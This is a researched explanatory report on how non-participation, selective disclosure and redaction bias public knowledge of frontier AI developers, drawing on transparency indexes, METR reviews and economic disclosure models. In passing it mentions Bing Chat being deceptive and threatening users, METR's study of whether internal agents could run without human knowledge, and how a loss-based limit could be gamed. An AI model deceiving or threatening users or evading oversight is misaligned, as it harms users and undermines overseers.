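# Selection effects in what the public and researchers learn about frontier AI developers

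## How outsiders learn what AI developers do, and what a selection effect is

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Chinese examples include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Governments, researchers and journalists want to know how these companies test their models, what goes wrong inside the companies, and how they respond. Most of the evidence comes through the companies or their staff, which affects how far outsiders can trust the overall picture.

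For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Stanford-led project, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies that build large AI models to report on their own practices, with 100 questions on topics such as training data, computing power and risk tests. Seven companies sent a report. The researchers then used public material to compile reports for six others they thought too important to leave out, among them Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The remaining ten were left out of the index. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, for instance, declined to take part, and Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied. Participation fell to 30 percent of the companies asked, from 74 percent a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

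The denominator here is the 23 companies the researchers asked. In other settings, it is everything that somebody could have reported. Anyone who sees only the published ranking, which lists 13 companies, may never learn that the researchers asked 23. Non-participation is when a company or person refuses a request for information or access, or does not reply. Selective disclosure is when they take part but reveal only some of the relevant facts.

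Both can produce a selection effect, which is a distortion that arises when the process that determines what we observe is related to what we want to measure. If the sixteen companies that sent no report kept quiet because they had little good to report, the seven reports make the industry look better than it is. The seven would still be a fair, though small, sample of the industry if the other companies had just lost the email.

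### Who decides whether a fact gets out

Facts leave a frontier developer by several routes, and the person who controls the exit differs from one to the next.

With scorecards like the Stanford index, the company decides whether to fill in the form. Scorers can use public documents instead, but the company chose what to put in those too. With surveys and interviews of staff, current and former employees decide whether to answer, though their contracts may limit what they can say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to speak ill of the company.

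Outside testers do not work for the developer whose model they examine, but the developer usually decides whether they get access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Some tests do not need the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports by METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do on their own. Developers cooperated in twelve, and the three done without company involvement all cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download and run.

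A company decides what to include in its own publications. Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report and gave an outside reviewer a fuller private version, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). With leaks and lawsuits, the decision falls to people the company does not control, such as an employee with a document, an opposing lawyer or a judge. Governments also withhold information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce key documents about a voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

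Legally required reports are the newest way for outsiders to learn what AI developers do. California passed what Fortune (2025) called the first law that makes frontier companies disclose safety information about catastrophic risks. Legislators choose what the reports must cover, but the companies still write them.

### Three stages at which evidence disappears

Researchers can lose evidence when a company decides whether to take part, when it decides what to reveal, and when they learn what they may publish. A single project can lose some evidence at each stage.

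A company's refusal to take part keeps more from the public than it may seem to, because companies publish new information when asked to report. When the Stanford team first asked companies for reports, in 2024, every company that it had also scored the year before published something new. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. A company that declines may have a comparable amount that it could have released.

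Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a company refused to share information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside developers could start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore know that these four companies finished, but not whether any others started and withdrew.

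Once a company agrees to take part in research, it controls what the researcher sees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, so they had no way to find anything the company might have left out of it.

The next stage is publication. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. A few weeks later, it gave the same evaluator far more access for a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The evaluators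 could still publish their top-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

The study with extensive access lost most of its best evidence to redaction, while the review with limited access lost nothing. Better access at one stage can shift the loss of information to the next, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

Researchers themselves also withhold information. In its pilot with the four companies, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It acknowledged that needing good working relationships influenced these choices. METR stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

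### Why an answer is missing

Statisticians sort missing data by the reason for the gap, and they recognise three cases.

Data can go missing by chance, such as when a request lands in a spam folder or the one person who could answer it is on leave. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random." The remaining answers are fewer but still representative.

Data can also be missing for reasons we can observe, which is confusingly called "missing at random." Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give the example of an employment survey in which some education and race groups respond less than others, but respondents and non-respondents within each group have the same employment rate. The raw average is wrong, but an analyst can correct it by taking the groups into account. The same method could not correct for the home country of AI companies in the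 2025 Stanford paper, because it needs at least some respondents in each group and none of the five Chinese companies named in the paper sent a report.

Missing data are especially hard to handle when a value is missing because of what that value is ("missing not at random," or "non-ignorable" non-response). The National Academies cite something close to this in a large American health survey that used eye photographs to measure diabetes and glucose intolerance. People who did not take part in that component were 59 percent more likely to report poor or fair health than respondents to the main survey, so an estimate from the photographs alone might find too little disease. The main survey gave statisticians a way to spot the problem, but researchers who study AI companies often have no equivalent.

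This last case is the likely one for frontier developers. A household may miss a survey because nobody was home, but a company asked about its safety tests generally knows, or can find out, the honest answer before it decides whether to reply, and that answer affects its reputation, sales and legal exposure. Outsiders cannot check whether the answer drove the decision, because they don't see the withheld answers and the replies they do receive contain no information about them.

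*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a case in which information is probably missing because of what it would reveal. Microsoft launched the chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023, and users found that it was sometimes deceptive or aggressive and even threatened them. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a public report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. The paper attributes this to public relations. That is an interpretation of Microsoft's motive, but a company would probably have said more about a success.

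A developer may withhold information because of its content even when that content isn't unfavorable. Anthropic, for example, said it made its redactions because the material would be useful to rivals. A reader who knows only that information was withheld because of its content knows that the visible part is unrepresentative, but not in which direction.

### The size of the error

The basic formula for the damage is short. Groves and Couper set it out for survey averages:

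error of the respondents' average = share not responding × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

The error is the respondents' average minus the average if everyone had answered. The share not responding is the number of silent companies or people divided by the denominator. The bracket is the respondents' average minus the nonrespondents' average. The formula follows because the full average is the average of the two groups, each weighted by its share. Subtracting this from the respondents' average leaves the gap between the groups multiplied by the silent group's share.

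Because the two terms multiply, a small value of one can offset a large value of the other. Groves and Couper work through four cases for a made-up survey of what people spend on clothing in a quarter:

| Response rate | Respondents' average | Non-respondents' average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $201 | $228 | −$1.35 |
| 95% | $201 | $501 | −$15.00 |
| 60% | $201 | $228 | −$10.80 |
| 60% | $201 | $501 | −$120.00 |

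A survey with a 95 percent response rate can be further off than one with a 60 percent response rate if its nonrespondents differ much more from its respondents. A high response rate keeps the error small only if the two groups are not too different, and the rate alone doesn't show whether they are.

This matters more when the number of developers is small and one of them can be extreme. Suppose eight of nine developers answer a question about serious incidents, a response rate of 89 percent, and each reports one incident a year. If the ninth had 28, the true average is four. The error is 1/9 × (1 − 28), or minus three, so the survey understates the average by three quarters. Totals have a further weakness. Incident counts cannot be negative, so adding up only the respondents' answers can make the total too low but never too high.

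Real data rarely allow the full calculation, because the non-respondents' average is usually unknown. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index is a partial exception. Five of its nine companies completed the institute's survey; Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that did not. Expert reviewers used public evidence to grade all nine, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. In the published scores, the five respondents average 1.83 and the four others 0.58. The formula gives 4/9 × (1.83 − 0.58), or about 0.56, so someone who looked only at the respondents would put the average at 1.83 instead of 1.27.

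That gap should be interpreted with some caution, because the two quantities are not independent. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers evidence they lacked for the companies that did not reply. Some of the difference therefore comes from not replying and does not reflect how carefully a company works.

### Silence does not prove bad practice

A company may refuse to take part for reasons other than having something to hide. Of the companies that turned down the Stanford team, one said that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency does not suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third that its staff were too busy. Such reasons are easy to give and outsiders can seldom check them, but a 100-question form does take real work. Trade secrets and security are also genuine concerns. For example, one of the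 Stanford indicators covers how a developer prevents the theft of its model, and a thorough answer could help a thief.

A company that doesn't answer one request for information may still disclose information elsewhere, so a refusal is also limited evidence of secrecy. In 2025, OpenAI sent the Stanford team a report and Anthropic did not, but Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on nearly every indicator where OpenAI did, and on some where OpenAI did not. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, did not reply to Stanford that year but did answer a survey recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Groves and Couper's account of non-response fits these cases better than a division into open and secretive companies. In their account, everyone has some probability of answering a given request, and chance determines whether they do each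 time.

The companies that answer the safety index's questions have changed from one edition to the next. In July 2025, xAI answered, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not. By December, Fortune reported, Meta was the only American company that had not answered. In the 2026 edition, Meta answered and xAI did not. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Their safety practices may have changed, or reviewers may have known more about Meta than before and less about xAI.

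## When a company gains by disclosing and when by staying silent

A company that can choose whether to answer a question about safety will compare how answering and staying silent would affect its reputation. Around 1980, economists developed a theory of this choice for sellers who know more about their product than buyers do. In its simplest version, silence doesn't protect any seller, because buyers assume the worst. Later versions explain why companies stay silent anyway, and they differ on what an outsider should conclude from that silence.

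### Why silence should give a seller away

Suppose a seller has a closed box that could hold zero to 100 apples. The seller can label the box or leave it blank, but cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that buyers should take a blank label to mean an empty box, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result, in which buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable.

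Economists use the term "unravelling" for a process in which each company's disclosure pushes the next-best company to disclose too. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and the public doesn't know which developer has which score. If all five keep quiet, the public can only assume that each has the average score, 50, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. The four still silent now average 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The average of the silent developers then falls to 30, so the one with 50 publishes, and then to 20, so the one with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and the public can work out that it has the lowest score.

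If AI companies behaved like this, their silence would hardly matter, since a reader could rank every silent company last. The case for reporting laws would also be weaker. Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that force sellers to disclose, and the argument implies that a ban on lying is enough.

The result holds only if disclosure is free and buyers can check it. The seller must also know the product's quality, and buyers must know that the seller knows and draw the right conclusion from silence. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world," which is not. A developer's statement that its model is safe is more like the doctor's claim, while a restaurant's hygiene grade is more like the diamond's weight, because an inspector awards it and diners know that every kitchen has one.

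### When publishing has a price

In 1983, the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure itself does a company no harm. Rivals might learn something useful from what it publishes, for example. Suppose safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing a result hurts a company as much as losing 20 points of reputation would.

Let *t* be the quality at which a company doesn't mind either way. If it publishes, it ends up with *t* − 20. If it stays silent, the public gives it the average quality of all silent companies, which run from 0 to *t* and so average *t*/2. Setting the two equal gives the threshold:

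*t* − 20 = *t*/2, so *t* = 40

Companies below 40 stay silent and average 20. The others publish and average 70, which is 20 points above the true average of 50. The formula for non-response error gives the same gap, because 40 percent of companies are silent and 0.4 × (70 − 20) = 20.

The public in this model isn't fooled about silent companies as a group, because it correctly puts them at 20. But it can't tell a company at 39 from one at 2, and anyone who averages only the published results gets 70. The same calculation works for other costs:

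| Cost of publishing | Companies stay silent below | Average of published results | Average of silent companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | none silent |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| 40 | 80 | 90 | 40 |

The published record looks better as fewer companies contribute to it. If companies' quality is spread evenly over a 100-point range, the average among those that publish exceeds the average for all companies by exactly the cost of publishing, measured in the same points. Once that cost reaches 50, no company gains by publishing.

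*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's general finding that a higher fixed cost of disclosure raises the threshold for disclosing. A later Verrecchia paper added that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding a precise result does a company more damage. This is discouraging for AI safety, where many tests give only a rough idea of how a model will behave. More precise tests might therefore lead companies to disclose more, even if no law changed.

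In a presentation on Verrecchia's 1983 model, Zhu suggests that disclosing something may do a company less competitive harm as time passes. This would lower the threshold for disclosure and could help explain why some companies report late. A developer loses little by publishing a fact about a model that nobody uses any more, but that fact is also less useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the current one.

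### When a company may have nothing to publish

In a 1985 model, another accounting researcher, Ronald Dye, kept disclosure free but allowed for companies that have no information. If the public can't tell a company with no test result from one with a bad result, the company with the bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no result.

Suppose half of companies have no result, and that these are no better or worse than the rest, so they average 50. The other half know their quality and stay silent if it is below *t*. For every 100 companies without a result, then, there are *t* companies hiding a bad one, and those average *t*/2. A company at the threshold must do equally well by publishing, which gives it *t*, or by taking the average of the silent group:

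*t* = (100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*)

Multiplying out gives *t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 41.4. Informed companies below about 41 stay silent, although publishing would cost them nothing. Their true average is about 21, but the public rates them at 41 because it can't tell them apart from uninformed companies.

To an outsider who sees only the published results, Dye's and Verrecchia's models are almost impossible to tell apart:

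| | Publishing costs 20 | Half have no result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of published results | 70 | 71 |
| Average of silent companies | 20 | 41 |
| Share of companies silent | 40% | 71% |
| True average | 50 | 50 |

A reader needs to know the total number of companies to see that many more are silent in the second case. It also helps to know how many of the silent companies ran the test, because silence deserves much more suspicion when a company certainly has a result.

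In Dye's model, a company can also gain by not testing. A company that suspects it would score 20 gets a rating of 41 if it has no result and says nothing. If it instead tested in secret and hid a bad result, it would still get 41, and it might get a good result it could disclose. Testing would always be at least as good as not testing if secret tests were free and hidden results stayed hidden. But tests cost money, and results can come out through a leak, a lawsuit or a reporting law, so a company that expects a bad result may be better off not testing.

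A law that made companies publish whatever results they have would therefore give them more reason to avoid testing. If the law instead required them to run the test and disclose that they had done so, companies withholding results could no longer pass as companies that had none.

### Whether people treat silence as bad news

Even when disclosure is free and companies are well informed, unravelling requires a sceptical audience. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one.

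In theory, receivers should have learned to take silence to mean the number was 1. In practice, senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender reported nothing. Senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld varied with how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average.

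A modest amount of trust is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, disclosure is free, every company is informed, and companies below a threshold *t* stay silent. If a quarter of the audience assumes that a silent company is average, at 50, and the rest correctly infer *t*/2, then *t* = 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20. The bottom fifth of companies stay silent, and the published average rises from 50 to 60. If the whole audience were that trusting, the threshold would be 50.

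Jin and colleagues found excessive trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Readers of AI companies' reports mostly lack such feedback too, since they rarely find out what a company left out. They often don't know that anyone asked the company a question, whereas receivers in the game knew there was a number. But a game with small payments is a poor guide to how investors, regulators or specialist researchers read a missing safety test. They have more at stake and more experience, so they may be harder to fool.

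### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their pretraining losses

An exchange between two frontier developers in late 2026, about how capable their models are rather than how safe, looks a lot like the start of unravelling. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. Developers use the figure in their own research, so an outsider has little reason to think that a silent company doesn't have it. The main obstacle to publishing is what the company would lose by doing so.

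On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed that developers use such figures to set common limits. He acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand," but said the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the disclosure "great and rare transparency" from a closed lab.

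Attention quickly turned to Anthropic. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI and adding, "More than Anthropic did!" The post called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their own scores, and said Anthropic should explain why if it thought the measure was poor.

On December 4, Anthropic released its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which describes the release as "responding in kind" and lists three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and includes three internal models that Anthropic had not released, according to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

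Kaplan's objections are substantial. Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks.

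In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to a letter that appears in real text. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones.

One leader published, observers asked about the other, and the other followed within two weeks, which fits the theory quite well. The timing of OpenAI's release fits too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a turning point in February 2026. If OpenAI had published a year earlier, the curve would have shown slow progress. It released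 data on the slow years only when it could also show much faster improvement. Anthropic also had good news, since its November internal model scored well above its best released model on overall ability.

Still, two companies provide little evidence of unravelling. Both gave safety as their reason for publishing, and reciprocity towards a rival is a simpler explanation of Anthropic's move than fear of what silence would suggest. For unravelling to occur, developers with less impressive figures would also have to publish, and they have more to lose by doing so.

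The figures do not meet Grossman's conditions either. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and thezvi notes that scores vary with the training data and with how a developer splits text into pieces. Readers can follow each company's progress over time but can't safely rank the companies against each other. If developers agreed to limits based on loss, they would also have a reason to make their models look weaker, and a higher loss would then count as good news.

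### Why large developers might settle for the middle

Scorecards fit the theory less well. In the 2025 Stanford index, large developers cluster around the middle ranks. If better disclosure scores steadily improved a company's reputation, and disclosure had few drawbacks, each developer should keep publishing more to get ahead of the next. The clustering makes more sense if companies mainly want to avoid a low rank. A company near the bottom may attract bad headlines and awkward questions from customers, but moving from the middle to the top may bring little benefit while adding work and giving rivals more information.

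Verrecchia's model offers another explanation. A scorecard covers many questions, and answering some could harm a company more than answering others. A company might describe its testing procedure, which does it little harm, but withhold the details of its training data because revealing them could harm it a lot. Large developers have similar rivals and legal worries, so they may end up with similar scores even if every one of them would like to be first. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. In both cases, a middling score is better evidence of what a company can reveal with little harm to itself than of how safe the company is.

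### Liability raises the price of bad news

If a model harms someone in a way that its developer had described in a published report, the injured person's lawyer can cite the report to argue that the company knew about the danger. Publishing a reassuring finding carries less of this risk, so the threat of liability most discourages the disclosures that the public most needs.

The earlier model can include this. Suppose that by publishing, a company loses 0.4 points for every point by which it falls short of 100, instead of a flat 20. A perfect company loses nothing, an average one still loses 20, and the worst loses 40. The threshold, where *t* − 0.4 × (100 − *t*) = *t*/2, rises from 40 to about 44. The average loss across all companies hasn't changed, but more of them stay silent because most of the loss falls on the weak ones.

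Staying silent also has legal risks. A court may punish a company that knew of a danger and failed to warn people, and in American lawsuits the other side can usually demand internal documents. That threat can lead companies to disclose bad news earlier. It can also give a company less reason to publish good results, because if companies expect to be punished for hiding problems, outsiders start to take silence as a sign that there are none. For a company that expects bad results, the threat strengthens the temptation in Dye's model, because a test that nobody ran leaves no document to find.

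Liability can sometimes take the place of disclosure. Grossman considered products whose quality is too hard to describe or check, but which visibly break down. A car buyer can't inspect every weld but will notice when the car stops. A confident seller can offer a full warranty, and buyers should be suspicious of anyone who offers less. An AI developer could promise to pay for harm that its model causes. But Grossman's argument assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, while harm from an AI model also depends on what its users do with it. A developer may therefore refuse to cover every harm because it is worried about what users will do, even if it is confident in its model.

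## Transparency scorecards and the companies that decline to answer

When a company doesn't answer a scorecard's questions, the scorers can search public documents for the answers, leave the company out, or mark it down. Their choice affects the company's score and can change what readers conclude about the whole industry. The Stanford index has scored some of these companies from public documents and left out others. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grade every company on the institute's list and can count a missing answer against a company.

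### How the Stanford index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. One indicator is whether the developer tested the model for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned that point, according to Wan and colleagues.

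Transparency scorecards award most points for disclosure, regardless of what is disclosed. A developer that publishes lax limits on acceptable risk can earn the same point as one that publishes strict limits, so a high score is evidence of openness and only indirectly of safety.

Two researchers score each indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 percent of 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. They then sent every company its draft scores, even those that had not sent a report, and gave them a week for a first response. Many companies followed up with emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their information on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. A company that ignores its draft scores therefore probably gets a lower final score than it could have.

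The way the researchers collect information has changed with each edition:

| Edition | Companies asked for a report | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | 10 | the researchers | 37 |
| 2024 | 19 | 14 | the companies | 58 |
| 2025 | 23 | 13 | seven companies, and the researchers for six more | 41 |

In 2023 the researchers used only the public record, so no company could avoid a score by refusing to cooperate. But the researchers could miss information, and companies had less reason to publish anything new. For the next edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the researchers asked companies to write the reports themselves. The information that companies made public in the process added 14.2 points to the 2024 average, which was 58.

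Under the new method, a company that sent no report got no score. This excluded five of the 19: 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI. Cohere and Inflection had scores from 2023, so they can be compared with the eight developers that appeared in both editions. The published averages imply that the two averaged roughly 28 in 2023, and the eight about 39. The index average rose by 21 points between the editions, but the eight gained only 19. Most of that difference arises because Cohere and Inflection had lowered the 2023 average. If both had taken part in 2024 and also gained 19 points, that year's average would have been about 1.4 points lower, so their refusal made the industry look slightly more transparent.

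### Who was missing in 2025

All seven companies that sent reports in 2025 had also done so in 2024: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers picked six more companies to write reports for, choosing Anthropic and xAI as developers at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese companies, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney to represent image models.

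The other companies got no score. Wan and colleagues count ten but name only nine. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. The researchers scored 13 companies, so ten is correct if they contacted 23, and the paper seems to have left out a name. Readers can't tell which company it was, or whether it declined or did not reply. The later section on statistical methods covers how far these ten could move the index average.

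One company declined on the grounds that this kind of transparency does not suit a company that sells to businesses. The index offers a partial test of that reason. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so selling to businesses doesn't seem to prevent disclosure, though the company may have had good reasons of its own. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for details about training data and risk tests because they build products on the model and take on some of its risks.

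Some companies also answer in one year and decline in another. Microsoft and Stability AI both sent reports in 2024 but declined in 2025, and Stability AI had been one of the more transparent companies in 2023.

### Company-written and team-written reports

Because the 2025 edition contains scores for companies that did not send a report, it offers something that most surveys lack: a comparison between those who answered and some of those who did not. Two of the six companies without a report of their own, Anthropic and DeepSeek, did comment on the draft that the researchers wrote for them. Scores follow the level of cooperation closely:

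| What the company did | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote its own report | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54 |
| Commented on the researchers' report | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32 | 39 |
| Neither | Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 18 |

(The paper elsewhere gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in the table fit its overall average of 40.69.)

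The six team-written reports average 25, which is 29 points below the company-written ones. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company can report facts that outsiders can't find, such as how it organises its staff. Companies that decline may also be less open in general. The first explanation would mean that the researchers' method lowers the scores of companies that decline. If the second is right, those companies would have scored poorly anyway, and leaving them out of the index would make the industry look more transparent than it is.

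The pattern across subjects supports the first explanation. Among the indicators on what goes into a model, 59 percent earned points only in company-written reports, compared with 17 percent of those on the model itself and 22 percent of those on its use. Outsiders can find out little about training data and computing power unless the company tells them. But IBM was the only company to earn every point on what goes into a model, so one unusually open company may account for much of the 59 percent.

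To test the second explanation, the researchers picked six indicators that a company can meet only by making something public. These are its code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a change log, terms of use, guidance on responsible use, and the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Company-written reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and team-written reports averaged 3.5. Information that only the company has can't explain this difference, so some of the 29-point gap must come from differences between the companies that decline to write a report and those that don't.

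How much depends on how one gets from six indicators to 100. Here are three ways to do it:

| Assumption | Points due to which companies declined | Points left for private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Team-written scores are lower in the same proportion on all indicators | 13 | 16 |
| The gap is equally wide, in percentage points, on all indicators | 18 | 11 |
| The same, but ignoring two of the six indicators that every company satisfied | 27 | 2 |

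The last row drops the change log and the terms of use, which couldn't reveal any difference because all 13 companies published them. With the four remaining indicators, almost the whole gap seems to come from which companies declined, but four indicators and 13 companies are too few for a reliable split. Whether a company releases code or weights also depends on its business plan, not just its attitude to disclosure.

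The 2024 edition allows another estimate, since new information added 14.2 points to the average company's score. If it added about as much in 2025, private facts would explain around half the gap, which is close to the figure in the first row. However, the questions had changed by 2025, and the benefit varied a great deal between companies. In 2024, new information supplied roughly half the points of AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting machine-generated content.

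Part of the gap also comes from public information that the researchers overlooked. They searched by hand for information on the six companies and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. The researchers combined the two sets of findings after checking the agent's for irrelevant material. Since each search missed so much that the other found, both probably missed some public information. The 2023 scores may have been too low for the same reason, since they came from human searching alone.

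The comparison also includes companies that are not frontier developers. Three of them, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, raise the average of the company-written reports. Without those three, and without Midjourney in the team-written group, the four remaining company-written reports average 36.5 and the five team-written ones 27.2, so the gap shrinks from 29 points to nine. Anthropic, whose report the researchers wrote, outscores Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote their own. For frontier developers, then, whether a company sent a report is a much weaker guide to its openness than the headline comparison suggests.

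Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. In 2024 they scored 51 and 55, slightly below the average of 56 for the seven companies that reported in both years. By 2025 the seven had lost two points on average, Anthropic had lost five and Mistral had lost 37. Anthropic's small loss suggests that, by working closely with the researchers on their draft, a company can recover much of what it loses by not writing a report. Mistral's loss is harder to interpret because the company had also switched its flagship from a model that anyone could download to a closed one, which probably lowered its score regardless of who wrote the report.

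Companies that submitted reports still left some questions unanswered. Google acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon did so for 33. In its comments, Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27. Google sometimes gave specific reasons, arguing for example that figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods when combined with other details. An open refusal like this earns no point, but it is more useful than a blank because the company can no longer pass for one that has no figure, as silent companies can in Dye's model.

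### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

A reader who saw only the headline averages would think that AI companies became far more secretive between 2024 and 2025. Most of the fall, though, comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The averages can be compared in steps:

| Companies and year of scores | Average |
|---|---|
| All 14 developers in the 2024 edition, 2024 scores | 57.9 |
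| The nine that were also in the 2025 edition, 2024 scores | 55.3 |
| The same nine, 2025 scores | 49.2 |
| All 13 companies in the 2025 edition, 2025 scores | 40.7 |

The average score fell by 17.2 points between the two editions. Lower scores among companies in both editions account for 6.1 points, just over a third of the fall. Another 2.6 points come from the departure of five developers that had averaged about 63. These included the highest scorer of 2024, a collaboration between BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow with 85 points, and the lowest, Adept with 33. The remaining 8.5 points come from the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Stanford CRFM lists the two Chinese companies at 32 and 26, and Midjourney and xAI at 14 each.

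Departures pushed the average up in 2024 and down in 2025, because Cohere and Inflection had below-average scores when they left, while the group that left a year later had above-average ones. This is one reason not to assume that a missing company is always a bad one. Not all of the later departures were refusals. Microsoft declined, Stability AI did not reply, and the paper does not list the other three among the companies that declined.

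The newcomers affected the average because the researchers scored companies that did not send a report, and none of the four sent one. Under the 2024 rule, they would have had no score, nor would Anthropic and Mistral, and the 2025 average would have been 54. The reported fall would have been four points instead of 17, even if every company had behaved the same way.

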